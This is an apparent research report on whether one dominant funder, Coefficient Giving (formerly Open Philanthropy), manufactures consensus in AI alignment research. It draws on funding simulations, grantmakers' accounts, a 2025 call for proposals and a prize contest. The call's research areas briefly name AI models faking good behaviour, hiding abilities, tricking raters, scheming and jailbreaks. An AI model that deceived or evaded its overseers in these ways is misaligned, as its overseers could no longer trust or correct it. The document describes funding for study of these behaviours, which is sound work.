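If there is a 10% chance that the groups were selected for their agreement, ten unanimous groups are weaker evidence that an agenda is good than three. Ten honest groups, each with a 70% chance of endorsing a good agenda, would all endorse it only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so unanimity among ten groups suggests selection. The outsider should raise the probability of selection from 10% to 55% after five endorsements and to 89% after ten.

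For the same reason, a dissenting grantee can make the majority more credible. If four of the five groups endorse the agenda and one rejects it, the funder evidently didn't pick all five for endorsing it, so the outsider can treat their views as independent again. The probability that the agenda is promising is then 82%, higher than the 70% when all five endorse it. This result assumes that the funder either excludes every dissenter or doesn't select for agreement at all. A real funder is more likely to favor groups that endorse the agenda without excluding every dissenter, so one dissenter wouldn't rule out selection.

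The funder's choice of groups may be evidence about the agenda. Grantmakers read proposals, consult experts and watch how earlier projects turned out, so they may be more likely to pick groups that endorse an agenda when the agenda is good. Their judgement should then count as one piece of evidence. If the funder certainly picked all five groups for their views and is exactly as discerning as one of them, the five endorsements are worth one, and the outsider should be 64% confident. If the funder is more discerning, and backs a good agenda with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, the outsider should be 80% confident, still well below the 94% that five independent groups would justify.

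A discerning funder could also improve the field by concentrating money on the best groups. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example based on a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding. If three independent jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, average competence is still 70%, but the majority is always right. The benefit depends on giving most of the votes, or the grants, to reliable people, who are hard to identify in alignment research.

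### How funding can shift an honest field

The worked examples leave out how a field changes over time as researchers retire, students copy their teachers, and people change their minds in response to results. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, simulated a field that changes in these ways and asked whether a company could mislead it without corrupting anyone.

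The model was inspired by a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 over how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and wanted studies that counted deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who held the same views before and after the companies funded him, went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. In 1989, results from a large randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By then they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

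The simulation has 20 researchers who compare the drug with no treatment. No treatment is truly better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. Each round runs as follows:

1. Each researcher tries whichever option they currently think better, between 50 and 100 times depending on how productive they are.
2. Their methods affect what they find. Every researcher has a personal success rate for each option, which lies above or below the true rate by a random amount.
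3. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Now and then someone leaves. The replacement copies the methods of an existing researcher, and the more trials a researcher runs, the likelier the newcomer is to copy them.
5. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, for example by giving it an apparent success rate above 48%.

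The money only lets some researchers do more of what they were already doing. It doesn't directly change anyone's beliefs or methods, but it gives the funded researchers more influence over colleagues and more students. If five of the 20 researchers qualify for 100 extra trials a round, and everyone could run 75 without funding, a newcomer will copy one of those five 44% of the time, even though they are a quarter of the field.

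Even small amounts of company money made the simulated field much less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same methods, the money had no such effect, because the company had nobody to favour. But varied methods also lowered accuracy when there was no company. "Diversity" in this model means that some researchers' methods are misleading, so the finding isn't evidence against diversity of ideas in general.

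Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, and the field did worse. For example, suppose two researchers can each run 60 trials unaided, and the company funds 20 more for the one whose methods favor the drug. That researcher reaches 80 trials and so also qualifies for public money, while the other gets nothing from either funder. The field did much better if the public funder did not count trials that the company had paid for.

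Alignment research seems to meet the model's conditions. Its groups use very different methods, from mathematical theory to experiments on existing models, groups with more money can train more newcomers, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, chooses whom to support. A new donor who looked for groups with many staff and publications would therefore tend to repeat Coefficient Giving's choices unintentionally. The donor could avoid this by asking what each group achieved per dollar or before its first large grant. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a public funder in medicine could find out which work companies had paid for. Tracing the funding would be easier in alignment research, where the main funder publishes most of its grants.

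They also object that the simulated company knows in advance which scientists' methods favour its drug. In their version, the company has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The simulation has 100 scientists, whose methods support the true hypothesis 55% of the time on average, and runs for 400 rounds. The company could still block agreement on the truth, and if methods varied enough, it could move the field to the opposite conclusion. To do so, it had to pick scientists at random half the time, because a company that committed early to a few never discovered the more useful ones.

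### Whether the funder wants a particular answer

The company in these simulations always favors the same false conclusion, whatever the trials show. Whether Coefficient Giving resembles it matters more than any other assumption. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also include a funder that has no preferred conclusion and picks scientists at random. When it was the only funder, every scientist ended up believing the truth, so concentration alone did no harm. When both funders were present, the company needed a wider spread of methods to mislead the field.

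Unlike a drug company, Coefficient Giving has no product to protect. It could spend the money on its other causes if alignment turned out to be easy. It can also change its mind, as it did about the returns to technical safety research.

But the company's rule is to fund researchers whose methods tend to produce a certain result, and a sincere grantmaker could follow much the same rule without any profit motive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably deceive its makers may regard an experiment that finds deception as careful, and one that finds none as too shallow to have caught it. If that judgement affects enough grants, the simulated field would drift exactly as it does under a drug company. If the funder's view were correct, the same mechanism would presumably move the field towards the truth faster, but the resulting agreement would still be weak evidence for outsiders.

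The resemblance is weak on narrow technical questions, such as which of two monitoring methods catches more sabotage by a model, because Coefficient Giving has no obvious favourite answer. It is stronger on the question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, since people who reject that possibility have little reason to apply for its grants.

Money from AI companies, and from donors whose wealth is in those companies' shares, fits the drug model more closely. A company that sells access to a model gains if researchers conclude that the model is safe enough to release. It can hire or fund researchers whose tests its models tend to pass, so it doesn't need to pressure anyone to reach that conclusion.

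### How long a field should disagree

A shared funder can also make a field settle too early by spreading the same information to everyone. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose model Holman and Bruner adapted, studied this problem in a 2010 version of it. Each researcher chooses between two methods, one of which is slightly better, and learns only about methods that they or their contacts use. If everyone abandons the better method after a run of bad luck, nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. Ulcer researchers abandoned the bacterial theory in this way after an influential 1954 paper against it.

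Zollman compared networks in which every researcher sees everyone's results with rings in which each sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were wrong more often, because one misleading batch of data reached everybody at once. In a ring, some researchers stuck with the better method long enough to win the others over. Researchers who began with strong opinions had a similar effect, since they didn't give up a method at the first bad result. Zollman concluded that a field benefits from transient diversity, disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that when a group had both sparse contact and strong opinions, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to reach the truth.

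The advantage of sparse networks depended on Zollman's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated his simulations at least 10,000 times for each combination of settings. Zollman had given the two methods success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the better method's rate to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the researchers found the truth 99.12% of the time in the connected network and 100% in the ring, but they took an average of 20 rounds in the connected network and 1,977 in the ring.

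Limiting contact therefore helps only if the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data per round, and theories that are difficult to tell apart. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, where diversity helped only on sufficiently difficult problems. Rosenstock and colleagues still supported Zollman's more general point, finding transient diversity useful in all the models they discussed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this diversity. There is also some empirical evidence. *Centralization and Scientific Progress* discusses such models alongside a large biomedical study by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, which found that centralised research communities are less likely to produce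 replicable results.

Alignment research has both easy and hard problems in this sense. Anyone with access to a current AI model can run thousands of trials on it in a day, so a false belief about that model shouldn't last long, however closely researchers are connected. Data on how systems far more capable than today's will behave is scarce and indirect, and rival theories often predict the same thing about current models. A retreat or shared office that brings everyone together is more likely to cause early agreement on questions about those future systems.

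Even there, cutting contact is a poor remedy because, as Rosenstock and colleagues point out, it withholds data from people who already have too little. They prefer that researchers keep exploring an unpopular theory while seeing all the evidence, or that a field require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. A dominant funder is well placed to arrange the first, since it can pay rival groups to persist, but it would have to deliberately support groups it thinks are less likely to be right.

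### How a sole funder should choose

In Zollman's model, researchers choose their own projects. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, gave that choice to a central funder and compared ways of making it. His model is a landscape on a square grid. Each point is a possible project, neighbouring points are similar projects, and height represents how valuable the results would be. At first nobody knows the heights. When a scientist starts a project, colleagues and the funder learn the height of every point within two steps of it.

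Grants last two to seven years. When a scientist's grant ends, the value of their project is added to the field's total, and they apply to move to the highest adjacent point. Newcomers apply with projects at random points, and the funder chooses among all the applicants. The simulation runs for 50 years. Finished projects lose their remaining value. In the fuller version, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere on the grid.

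Avin tested five rules:

- Perfect knowledge: fund the most valuable projects, including those whose value nobody could know in advance. This is a benchmark, and no real funder could follow it.
- Peer review: fund the most valuable projects among those whose value is already visible, and reject the rest.
- Incumbents only: renew every existing grant and admit nobody new.
- Lottery: draw applicants at random.
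- Triage: give half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar to judge.

On grids of 100 by 100 or larger, the lottery and triage accumulated much more value than peer review. Peer review kept money near places that scientists had already explored, and those places became less valuable as people worked on them. On the larger grids of the fuller version, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect knowledge. Peer review improved when reviewers could see four or five steps instead of two, but triage stayed ahead. Avin based the short range partly on a study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues. Reviewers in that study gave the highest scores to proposals that were about half novel, and scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new.

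Every run has one funder, so the model can't show whether several funders would do better. It suggests that a sole funder can keep a field varied if it sometimes backs projects it can't evaluate. As Avin acknowledges, the results also depend on modelling choices that favour exploration, since value disappears where people have worked and reappears far away. All the scientists are equally able, and they share nothing until their projects end. If experience mattered more, a lottery that often replaces experienced people would look worse.

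In Avin's model, peer reviewers know exactly what every familiar project is worth. Grantmakers in alignment research can't be that well informed, since people still disagree about the value of agendas that are a decade old. That strengthens the case for setting aside some money for work that the main assessors can't judge. The nearest existing equivalent, Manifund's regranting, is small. Some public agencies have tried awarding grants by lottery.

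Avin's funder is also passive and only chooses among the proposals that arrive, so the model leaves out steering.

### Private patrons and expert panels

*Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) argues from history that central funding has made science more cautious about theory. Before the mid-nineteenth century, people with private means or aristocratic patrons did most research. Patrons sometimes imposed conditions, but few understood the subject well enough to dictate methods or theories, and their whims differed. Once science became a profession, researchers needed their colleagues' approval to make a living. After the Second World War, American scientists came to rely on a few government agencies for funding, and had to persuade a panel of experts in the current theory before they could start a project. Large collaborations then made junior researchers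 dependent on senior ones who had to keep the grants coming.

Some of Stanford's evidence is statistical. The median age at which researchers with doctorates won their first major grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. The share of the agency's competitive research awards going to people under 40 fell from more than half in 1980 to less than 17% in 2003. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies that supported conventional treatments above equally strong ones that supported unorthodox treatments. Much of the remaining evidence is testimony from scientists and officials. Stanford concedes that people who lose out under any system may call it conservative, and gives more weight to similar complaints from the administrators who run the system.

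The figures on age could have other causes, such as longer training, and they don't show that theories became less varied. Funding may also not be the only source of caution. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, distinguishes forces within science from pressures outside it, and researchers could hold on to their theories for reasons internal to science even if money were plentiful.

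Stanford mainly criticizes review by expert panels, whereas Coefficient Giving is a private patron. It can approve a very large grant within weeks and back an odd idea because one staff member likes it. In those respects it resembles the older patrons whom Stanford regards as less of a threat to new theories. But there were many of those patrons, so one patron's whim did little damage, while a whim of the largest funder affects most of the field. Unlike eighteenth-century aristocratic patrons, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also know the subject well enough to prefer some methods and theories to others.

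Stanford proposes distributing money in several ways at once, including prizes and grants to people instead of projects, without abolishing peer review. He accepts that more money would then go to work that achieves nothing. He thinks this waste is easier to justify if current theories are likely to be wrong, and harder if the best of them are roughly true, as scientific realists believe. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* examines what realists should conclude from this. Realists usually have mature sciences such as chemistry in mind. Alignment research has no theory with a comparable record of success, so even a realist has reason to want funding for people who think the field's present assumptions are mistaken.

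## Grantmakers' own accounts: how one funder can steer many groups

Unlike the passive funder in Avin's model, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers publish lists of the research they want, suggest projects, rework proposals, recruit founders and introduce grantees to one another. They have written about this work mostly to attract applicants and new colleagues, so they have some reason to exaggerate their influence. They have little reason to hide it because they consider it part of doing the job well.

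### What the 2025 call asked for

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for technical safety research grants and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five groups, marks some as favourites, and says that proposals in others must meet a high standard.

| Group | Kind of research | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
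|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | One team tries to make a model misbehave while another tries to prevent it | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Whether models fake good behaviour, hide abilities or trick the people who rate them | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Reading or changing what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Estimating rare failures, and theory about how training shapes a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
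| Alternative approaches | Conceptual analysis of the risks, and entirely new agendas for superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three of the 21 research areas on its list. It advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those three and, ideally, to choose a favourite. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a long guide to the areas, gives two reasons for the high bar. Work in the three areas had made little progress for the interest it attracted, and the staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Open Philanthropy also warned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance.

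The second reason resembles the weakness of peer review in Avin's model, where reviewers fund work close to what they can already see. Open Philanthropy made a small allowance for this by offering three-to-six-month planning grants to people with new ideas for aligning superintelligence.

In other ways the call was open. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy asked them to have a low bar for sending one. It welcomed newcomers to safety research, offered grants from $50,000 to $5 million, and had some money available for work outside the 21 areas. In the guide's area on how models represent concepts, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied tool for the job, because it didn't want too much work on a small part of the research landscape.

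But the areas vary more in method than in the danger they address. Open Philanthropy explained its choices with two scenarios. In the first, AI agents of roughly human ability develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI far exceeds human ability and today's safety techniques stop working. Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to these scenarios. The request is reasonable in a call for alignment research, but it gave applicants with other concerns a reason to recast their projects.

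Some eligibility rules depend on disputed forecasts. In its funding area on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules), Open Philanthropy wanted only cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded cases where the model hallucinates or makes a mistake, because it expected those failures to disappear as models improved. A researcher who expects ordinary mistakes by powerful systems to cause the worst accidents could not have used money from this area to test Open Philanthropy's forecast.

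### How an applicant would fit a project to the call

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how a language model tracks what each character in a story believes. The question is about the model's internals, so the student looks at the transparency group.

1. The area on representing concepts is a poor fit. Applicants there must name a limitation of sparse autoencoders that their project would tackle, and the student has no particular interest in that tool.
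2. The area on monitoring looks better. It covers probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Open Philanthropy was especially keen on probes that detect falsehoods, so the student now asks whether the model believes its own statements.
3. Proposals in this area must compare probes with strong alternatives. The student adds a test against a copy of the model trained to classify the same statements.
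4. One area in the group is a favourite, on practical uses of access to a model's internals. To qualify for it, the student proposes to change the model's internal activity so that it stops concealing information, and to check whether this works better than prompting or further training.
5. The student explains in the expression of interest that the method could help to catch misaligned agents.

A project about stories has become one about lie detection. The new version may well be better science, since it has proper comparisons and a clearer use. Other applicants who began with different questions could make similar changes and end up with similar projects.

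The criteria don't specify what the student should find. The probe could fail, and the guide cites earlier studies in which methods that use a model's internals did no better than simpler ones. The guide also invites work that checks alarming results, such as testing whether models that appear to deceive their supervisors are only playing a role, and whether a well-known finding about hidden triggers in models can be replicated.

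A few preferences do favour settings where something goes wrong. For research on models that trick their human raters, Open Philanthropy was most interested in cases where the raters' errors were severely exploitable. Such cases are useful for studying the problem and developing defences, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, so readers shouldn't treat demonstrations from this area as estimates of the risk.

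Open Philanthropy also asked for critiques of existing research agendas, but put them under conceptual work, one of the three areas with a high bar. It preferred critics who had done the kind of research they were criticising. This preference probably raises the quality of the criticism and makes it less likely to come from people who rejected the agenda at the start.

The list can influence people who never apply for funding. Peter Favaloro, who introduced it to alignment researchers, called it "opinionated" and hoped it would help technical people who were starting out. It contains about a hundred example projects, and at least one newcomer has used it to think about which experiments to learn to run. Favaloro also invited disagreement about the priorities. In the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one reader questioned the value of research on AI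 debate and similar methods and wanted more work like the new agendas for superintelligence. The same reader later conceded being at least partly wrong.

### Suggesting projects and reshaping proposals

Grantmakers also reach researchers who haven't yet written a proposal. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He writes calls for proposals, pitches research agendas to promising people and encourages applicants to aim at better targets or make bigger plans.

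In one case, Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal a $1 million grant to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded the company Theorem and say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. This is good evidence that a grantmaker changed what two people worked on, but it doesn't show whether their view of AI risk changed.

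One of Mendel's colleagues thinks that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well. The colleague also believes that many of the researchers Mendel funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If so, one hire affected how many people entered those two areas.

Julian Hazell worked on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, so his examples apply less directly to alignment research. In March 2026, shortly after leaving, he listed ways a grantmaker can change an application. The grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, lengthen or shorten the grant, make the second half depend on milestones, or suggest a role to hire for. Grantmakers can also propose a new line of work to an existing group, or design an organisation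 and look for people to found it.

Hazell used some of this influence on the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. 80,000 Hours reports that he suggested it launch a fellowship to teach practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant from Coefficient Giving persuaded it to go ahead. This is probably typical of steering that goes well, in that the funder picks one of a group's own ideas and makes it affordable. The group's other ideas then become less attractive by comparison, even though nobody has argued against them.

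According to 80,000 Hours, applicants may also treat a grantmaker's passing thought as a condition and go to great lengths to satisfy it. They may flatter the grantmaker too, who then can't tell whether praise is sincere. A grantmaker with a mistaken view of alignment is therefore unlikely to hear about it from an applicant, who has come to discuss a particular project and has a lot to lose by changing the subject.

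Coefficient Giving has recently expanded its efforts to help start new organisations. It says that when its staff think an organisation ought to exist and doesn't, they consider it part of their job to help create it. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety initiatives, includes talent scouts, payments for successful referrals, pitch days and workshops. Hazell reported that Coefficient Giving had paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking. The pause makes it harder for people its staff don't already know to be considered, because grantmakers who go looking for people tend to find those already visible to them.

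The grantmakers' main reply is that they have less of a plan than outsiders imagine. Mendel calls the team's technical strategy underdeveloped and says that even junior staff can help shape it. When the team isn't funding something, he says, there is a good chance that nobody has had time to think about it or knows enough to judge the proposals. Such gaps come from a shortage of staff, and a new colleague could fill them.

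This is a good answer to anyone who suspects a deliberate attempt to impose one view, but a weaker one to the worry about manufactured consensus, which doesn't require intent. If nobody on the staff can assess an unusual theory, its supporters go unfunded, just as they would if the staff had rejected it.

Grantees also keep some freedom after they get the money. The 2025 call allowed existing research nonprofits to apply for general support, which isn't tied to a particular project, and Coefficient Giving says it wants its strongest grantees to be free to pursue their own top priorities. That freedom would matter most to groups that had already won the funder's confidence, and it lasts only until a grant needs renewing.

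### A small group of grantmakers

Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 counting managers, advisers and similar roles. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Manifund's later figure of roughly 140, published in November 2026, may include more kinds of work. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17–33 million.

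Grantmakers also consult one another. Hazell mentions talking to grantmakers inside and outside his organisation so they could advise each other on decisions. These conversations help catch bad grants, but they also make the funders' judgements less independent than one would expect from the number of separate funders.

New recruits may not add much variety. Mendel wants people who could succeed as researchers, and says it helps if they have good contacts and already know technical AI safety well. He came from Apollo Research, a safety group that his team funds. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which the training programme's fellows work as junior grantmakers under Mendel and his colleagues. They may investigate grants, pitch neglected work to potential grantees, or draft part of a future call for proposals. Drafting usually involves a long literature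 review and consulting many outsiders, so the funder's calls don't simply reflect its staff's views. But if the drafters mostly consult researchers whom the funder already supports, the calls will present those researchers' priorities as the funder's.

Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who must agree to each grant, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This could increase variety, since an unusual project no longer has to satisfy a panel. But colleagues also have fewer chances to notice that an investigator keeps backing the same kind of work.

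### Memos, introductions and meetings

Hazell spent about a third of his time on work other than making grants. He describes writing memos on priorities, some for colleagues and some for the wider field, and giving grantees strategic advice. Grantmakers also introduce people who might work together, suggest job candidates, and bring grantees together to make quick progress on a topic; Hazell's example is the top AI policy priorities for 2026.

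80,000 Hours adds that one grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a company and help run a safety organisation. Alex Lawsen, a senior programme officer at Coefficient Giving, has done a fair amount of headhunting, especially for grantees' boards. A board appointment could outlast the grant and affect many later decisions. But a grantmaker who suggests a board member may only be giving a small group a contact it lacks.

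A meeting of grantees can make opinions more alike or bring disagreements into the open, depending on who attends and whether they write down their views before the discussion. Hazell doesn't describe how his meetings ran. The formal models suggest the risk is greatest on questions with little data, such as policy priorities for AI systems that don't yet exist.

Transformer argues that this closeness has already affected what people study. It describes funders and researchers who share a few buildings, mostly around Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and who are often friends or partners as well as colleagues. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi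 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, joked in a 2024 paper that there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed grant recipients.

Interpretability is a less convincing example of control through grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that it received far more scientific attention than its grant money would predict, and companies do much of the work. Google DeepMind had just said it was pulling back from some of its own interpretability work when Transformer's article appeared. Hendrycks could still be right that company leaders and grantmakers made the subject fashionable, because fashion can spread through conversation without much funding. Testing this would require knowing when researchers took up the subject and whom they had been talking to.

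Close contact also has an ordinary explanation. Few people worked on alignment for most of its history, and small scientific fields are usually sociable.

### Reports on timelines, and prizes for disagreeing

Open Philanthropy also produced some of the field's background reading, and its own staff wrote its best-known reports. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Open Philanthropy* records that the blogger Scott Alexander later explained this "biological anchors" model to a much wider audience. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, another staff member, published a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe.

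A report like this can help people disagree by stating assumptions they can challenge one at a time. It can also set the terms of the discussion, since researchers who argue over which biological quantity to use have already accepted that they should forecast computing power.

The 2025 guide shows how staff writing can reach applicants. People proposing new agendas for superintelligence had to explain how their work would deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. To read about the problem, Open Philanthropy referred them to its own employees Cotra and Carlsmith, along with outsiders such as Evan Hubinger and Nate Soares.

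Beliefs about timelines affect grants too. Coefficient Giving says that many experts, and its own head of AI and biosecurity grants, now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. One of its teams plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. Its other AI teams hedge across timelines, which should protect slower research to some extent.

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy also launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for new considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and catastrophic risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) confirms that total.

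The winning essays challenged the funder's position on several fronts:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves alignment behind.
- David Wheaton put the chance that deceptive alignment arises by default below 1%.
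- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe.
- Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs to a risk forecast affects its result.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 in connection with a forecasting tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had not funded the tournament itself, but had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research before the results came out. A funder that wanted only agreement would be very unlikely to publicize these arguments.

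The prizes seem to have changed few minds among the judges. When readers asked in the comments on *Announcing the Winners* how Open Philanthropy's views had moved, Schukraft answered that its employees held varied opinions, and that the entries had not collectively moved even the judges' views very much. The judges had looked for the best challenges to their position, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than they were. In this case the pressure against rewarding sceptics came from the audience. Another reader was upset that the choice of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just when the problem was becoming urgent.

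In the contest, the funder also asked sceptics to argue in its own terms. An essay could succeed by changing a judge's probability for advanced AI or for a catastrophe, by clarifying a concept, or by identifying a point the disagreement depended on. Someone who thought such probabilities were meaningless would have found it harder to enter.

Still, some of the sceptics' work reached applicants for later grants. Under theory, the 2025 guide lists Wheaton and Pope among the people who have discussed how likely scheming is, alongside authors who take the danger more seriously. Open Philanthropy wanted research to settle the question. This is better evidence of openness than the prizes, because it showed the disagreement to people who were deciding what to study. A one-off prize also can't keep a sceptic in the field. The prizes totalled $300,000, less than 1% of the expected spending under the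 2025 call.

### Training and career advice

Many people meet the field's ideas well before they apply for a grant, often through programs that Coefficient Giving funds, such as the BlueDot courses and MATS. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Its review of grantmaking recommends AI safety grantmaking as a potentially very high-impact career. The review draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving staff, and its author is a former employee of the funder. The advice may be sound, but Hazell, Mendel and 80,000 Hours are not three independent sources for it.

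*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives some figures on what influences people. In a 2023 survey, 329 respondents named up to four main influences without prompting:

| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |

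The funder's direct influence looks small in this survey. Its indirect influence is larger, since five times as many respondents named 80,000 Hours, which it funds. But several of the influences named owe little to its grants. Singer and Yudkowsky were writing long before Open Philanthropy existed, and the people they influenced might have reached similar views without it. The survey also relies on respondents' own judgments of what influenced them, which are not always accurate.

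### An outside study of the community

Unlike the accounts from grantmakers and 80,000 Hours, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is a study by people outside the field. Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, led four colleagues in examining how social, intellectual and organisational practices create and maintain what they call the AI safety epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

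They examined channels ranging from career advice to prize competitions, and concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a university group, read the same few books as everyone else, take a job at an AI company, keep reading the forums, and by then be helping to produce the material that recruits new students.

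The researchers include prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community, whereas Open Philanthropy presented its contest as a way to challenge its own views. Both descriptions can be true, because a contest may reward people for disagreeing with the conclusion while teaching a wider group of entrants to discuss the problem in the community's language.

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explains that the team began with the Future Fund, the foundation of the failed exchange FTX. That was a sensible way to find a community that was still small, but it meant the researchers started from people and projects that one funder with roots in effective altruism had chosen. They would naturally find many shared ideas there, and a study that started from the funder's rejected applicants might have found fewer. Their analysis describes how the community works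 but doesn't separate the effect of money from the effects of shared reading, friendship or evidence.

The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a later talk by Ahmed on AI safety and "the rise of epistemic monoculture", with preliminary findings from interviews with people who work on alignment. Interviews could show whether researchers feel that funders have influenced their choices. But to establish that there is a monoculture, one would also have to measure how much alignment researchers disagree and compare that with other fields.

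The grantmakers' documents show that they intend to shape which topics researchers work on and have many opportunities to do so, but the documents don't measure any effect on researchers' beliefs. Coefficient Giving could check how much projects changed during its 2025 call by comparing applicants' initial 300-word submissions with the full proposals sent later by those who progressed. It should already hold both, although the comparison would miss any changes applicants made between reading the call and first writing in. Finding out whether grants change beliefs would require asking researchers, including those who were turned down, for their views on AI risk when they apply and again some years later.

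## Cases where funding was refused, withdrawn or feared

Comparing researchers' views before and after a grant would take years. Grants that end suddenly offer a quicker but rougher test. If money shapes what people study or say, their topics or stated views should change when the funding stops. If neither changes, something else is probably sustaining them.

Most accounts of refused, withdrawn or feared funding come from people who lost funding, gave it or were trying to raise more. Hardly any compare a group that lost funding with a similar group that kept it.

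### The collapse of FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its foundation's Future Fund had been making grants for less than a year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay on Substack, puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year in AI safety grants. The figure is approximate at best, since the essay elsewhere confuses Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants with everything it has given since 2011. Open Philanthropy was growing over the same period, and Berger (2024) reported that its annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million across all causes.

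FTX's collapse changed some people's opinions about funding. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of plurality, and that he became "quite fixated" on finding other donors after it was gone. A commenter in the same discussion largely regretted having discouraged people from taking well-paid jobs in order to donate.

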